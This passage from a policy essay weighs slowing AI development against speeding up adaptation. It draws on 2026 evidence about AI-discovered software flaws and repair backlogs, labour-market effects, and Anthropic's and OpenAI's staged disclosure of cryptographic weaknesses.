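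The second step is the most open to doubt. A vaccine maker might receive a small part of the benefit and most of the blame for side effects, so it could move more slowly than is good for society, and a speed limit cannot make it go faster. The model also leaves out rivals in other countries, since it has only one developer, who cannot undo any scaling up. A policy that does best in the worst case can delay benefits more than necessary in ordinary cases.

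Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the result still holds if waiting gives governments time to make a dangerous technology safe. They do not settle where the limit should be or who should set it, and Amodei and his critics disagree mostly about those two questions.

### Security flaws in 2026

Software security offers the clearest recent evidence that people are falling behind. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

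Software repairs have not kept up with the flaws AI is finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the total, though some reports may have been recent and some fixes may not have reached the ledger.

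An unrepaired flaw does no damage until an attacker finds it. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck. But at a constant share, doubling the number of flaws would double the number exploited. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

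Maintainers also have limited time to fix flaws. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, so a flaw that only Anthropic's AI can find today may be within criminals' reach by mid-2027. In August, AI companies signed a letter urging everyone to use this "defenders' window" to repair old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

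### Jobs, pay and productivity

The economic evidence is much less clear. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026).

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But workers' share of income had been falling for decades before companies used AI models. AI could also lower it without replacing any workers, since a chip maker's profits can rise much faster than its payroll.

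Two studies from 2025 looked at jobs directly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*) studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

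These findings may be compatible, because employers can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. If so, AI is hurting a group that is safe in Lehr and Restrepo's model, where new workers start their careers in undisrupted jobs. A tax meant to protect people already employed might then miss many of those who need help. But other causes, such as a general slump in hiring at technology companies, are hard to rule out, and both studies predate the AI agents of 2026. AI may explain part of the trouble young workers have had, but how much it has contributed to the fall in labour income is unknown.

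### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to release a discovery that many organisations were not ready for. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so organisations would have to replace the affected algorithms instead of patching the software that uses them.

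A replacement already existed. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics, which its designers chose to resist future quantum computers, and the new weaknesses do not affect the American standards for it. The announcements came in this order:

1. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.
2. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster, as Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The NCSC advised British organisations to act urgently too.
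3. On 3 December, the NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. It had learned of it from the US through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
4. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement identifying themselves as the source. They said the public faced no immediate threat, and moved their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

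*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Withholding the methods gives defenders a head start, but probably not a long one. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they note in their statement that other countries also have AI laboratories. If a hostile group rediscovered a method in mid-2028, Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished switching a year earlier, but an organisation that took until 1 January 2031 would be exposed for two and a half years. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) gives that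 date as the unchanged British target for the most urgent work. Switching also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Independent cryptographers cannot check the findings, and an organisation with a limited budget cannot tell which of its algorithms to replace first. The NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so foreign governments and companies have to trust that it will not exploit the weaknesses while others are still replacing their algorithms.

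The order still seems right. Publishing the methods at once would have helped attackers immediately, while defenders need months or years to switch. Saying nothing would have left most organisations on their old schedules. But the plan worked this well only because researchers had spent years preparing the new standards. If AI found a cheap way to make a dangerous virus and no vaccine existed, telling the government first would gain time but wouldn't give anyone a ready defence.

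The case only partly supports slowing AI. Organisations would have had more time to finish a switch they had already planned if every laboratory had slowed down, but if only these two laboratories had, someone less careful could have found the weaknesses first. Withholding the models and methods while defenders prepare avoids that problem and slows release without stopping research.

### Slowing AI or speeding adaptation

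MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments and companies to prepare now for rapid progress, though they do not argue that it is worse than progress at the usual pace. Governments could make it easier for officials to use advanced AI and start designing institutions for new problems such as the rights of digital beings. Developers could build AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions. Some of this has to happen early, because countries may agree to share power while nobody knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual winner will have little reason to.

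Speeding up adaptation has a clear advantage over slowing AI when people already know what to do. Suppose AI finds 500 flaws a month in a group of programs whose maintainers can repair 100, so the backlog grows by 400 a month. Halving the rate of discovery would still leave it growing by 150 a month. AI tools that let maintainers repair 500 a month would stop the growth without hiding any flaws from defenders.

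Organisations can also prepare before they know which problem will arise. According to Otto, the December warning made agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly, the real measure of readiness. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) likewise advises organisations to keep pace with a field developing faster than usual. Making algorithms easy to replace also prepares a company for the next discovery, whereas a delay helps only if the company uses the time.

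Adaptation is harder to speed up when it depends on people's lives and careers. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the share of workers still in disrupted jobs depends on the rate at which they leave multiplied by the time elapsed. If 2.7% leave each year, 76% remain after ten years and 58% after twenty. Doubling the rate would reduce the share to 58% in ten years, which would help these workers as much as a ten-year delay, without postponing cures. But Lehr and Restrepo's estimates for automation, Chinese imports and a trade reform in Colombia all fall between 1.8% and 3% a year, and no government has shown that it can double the rate.
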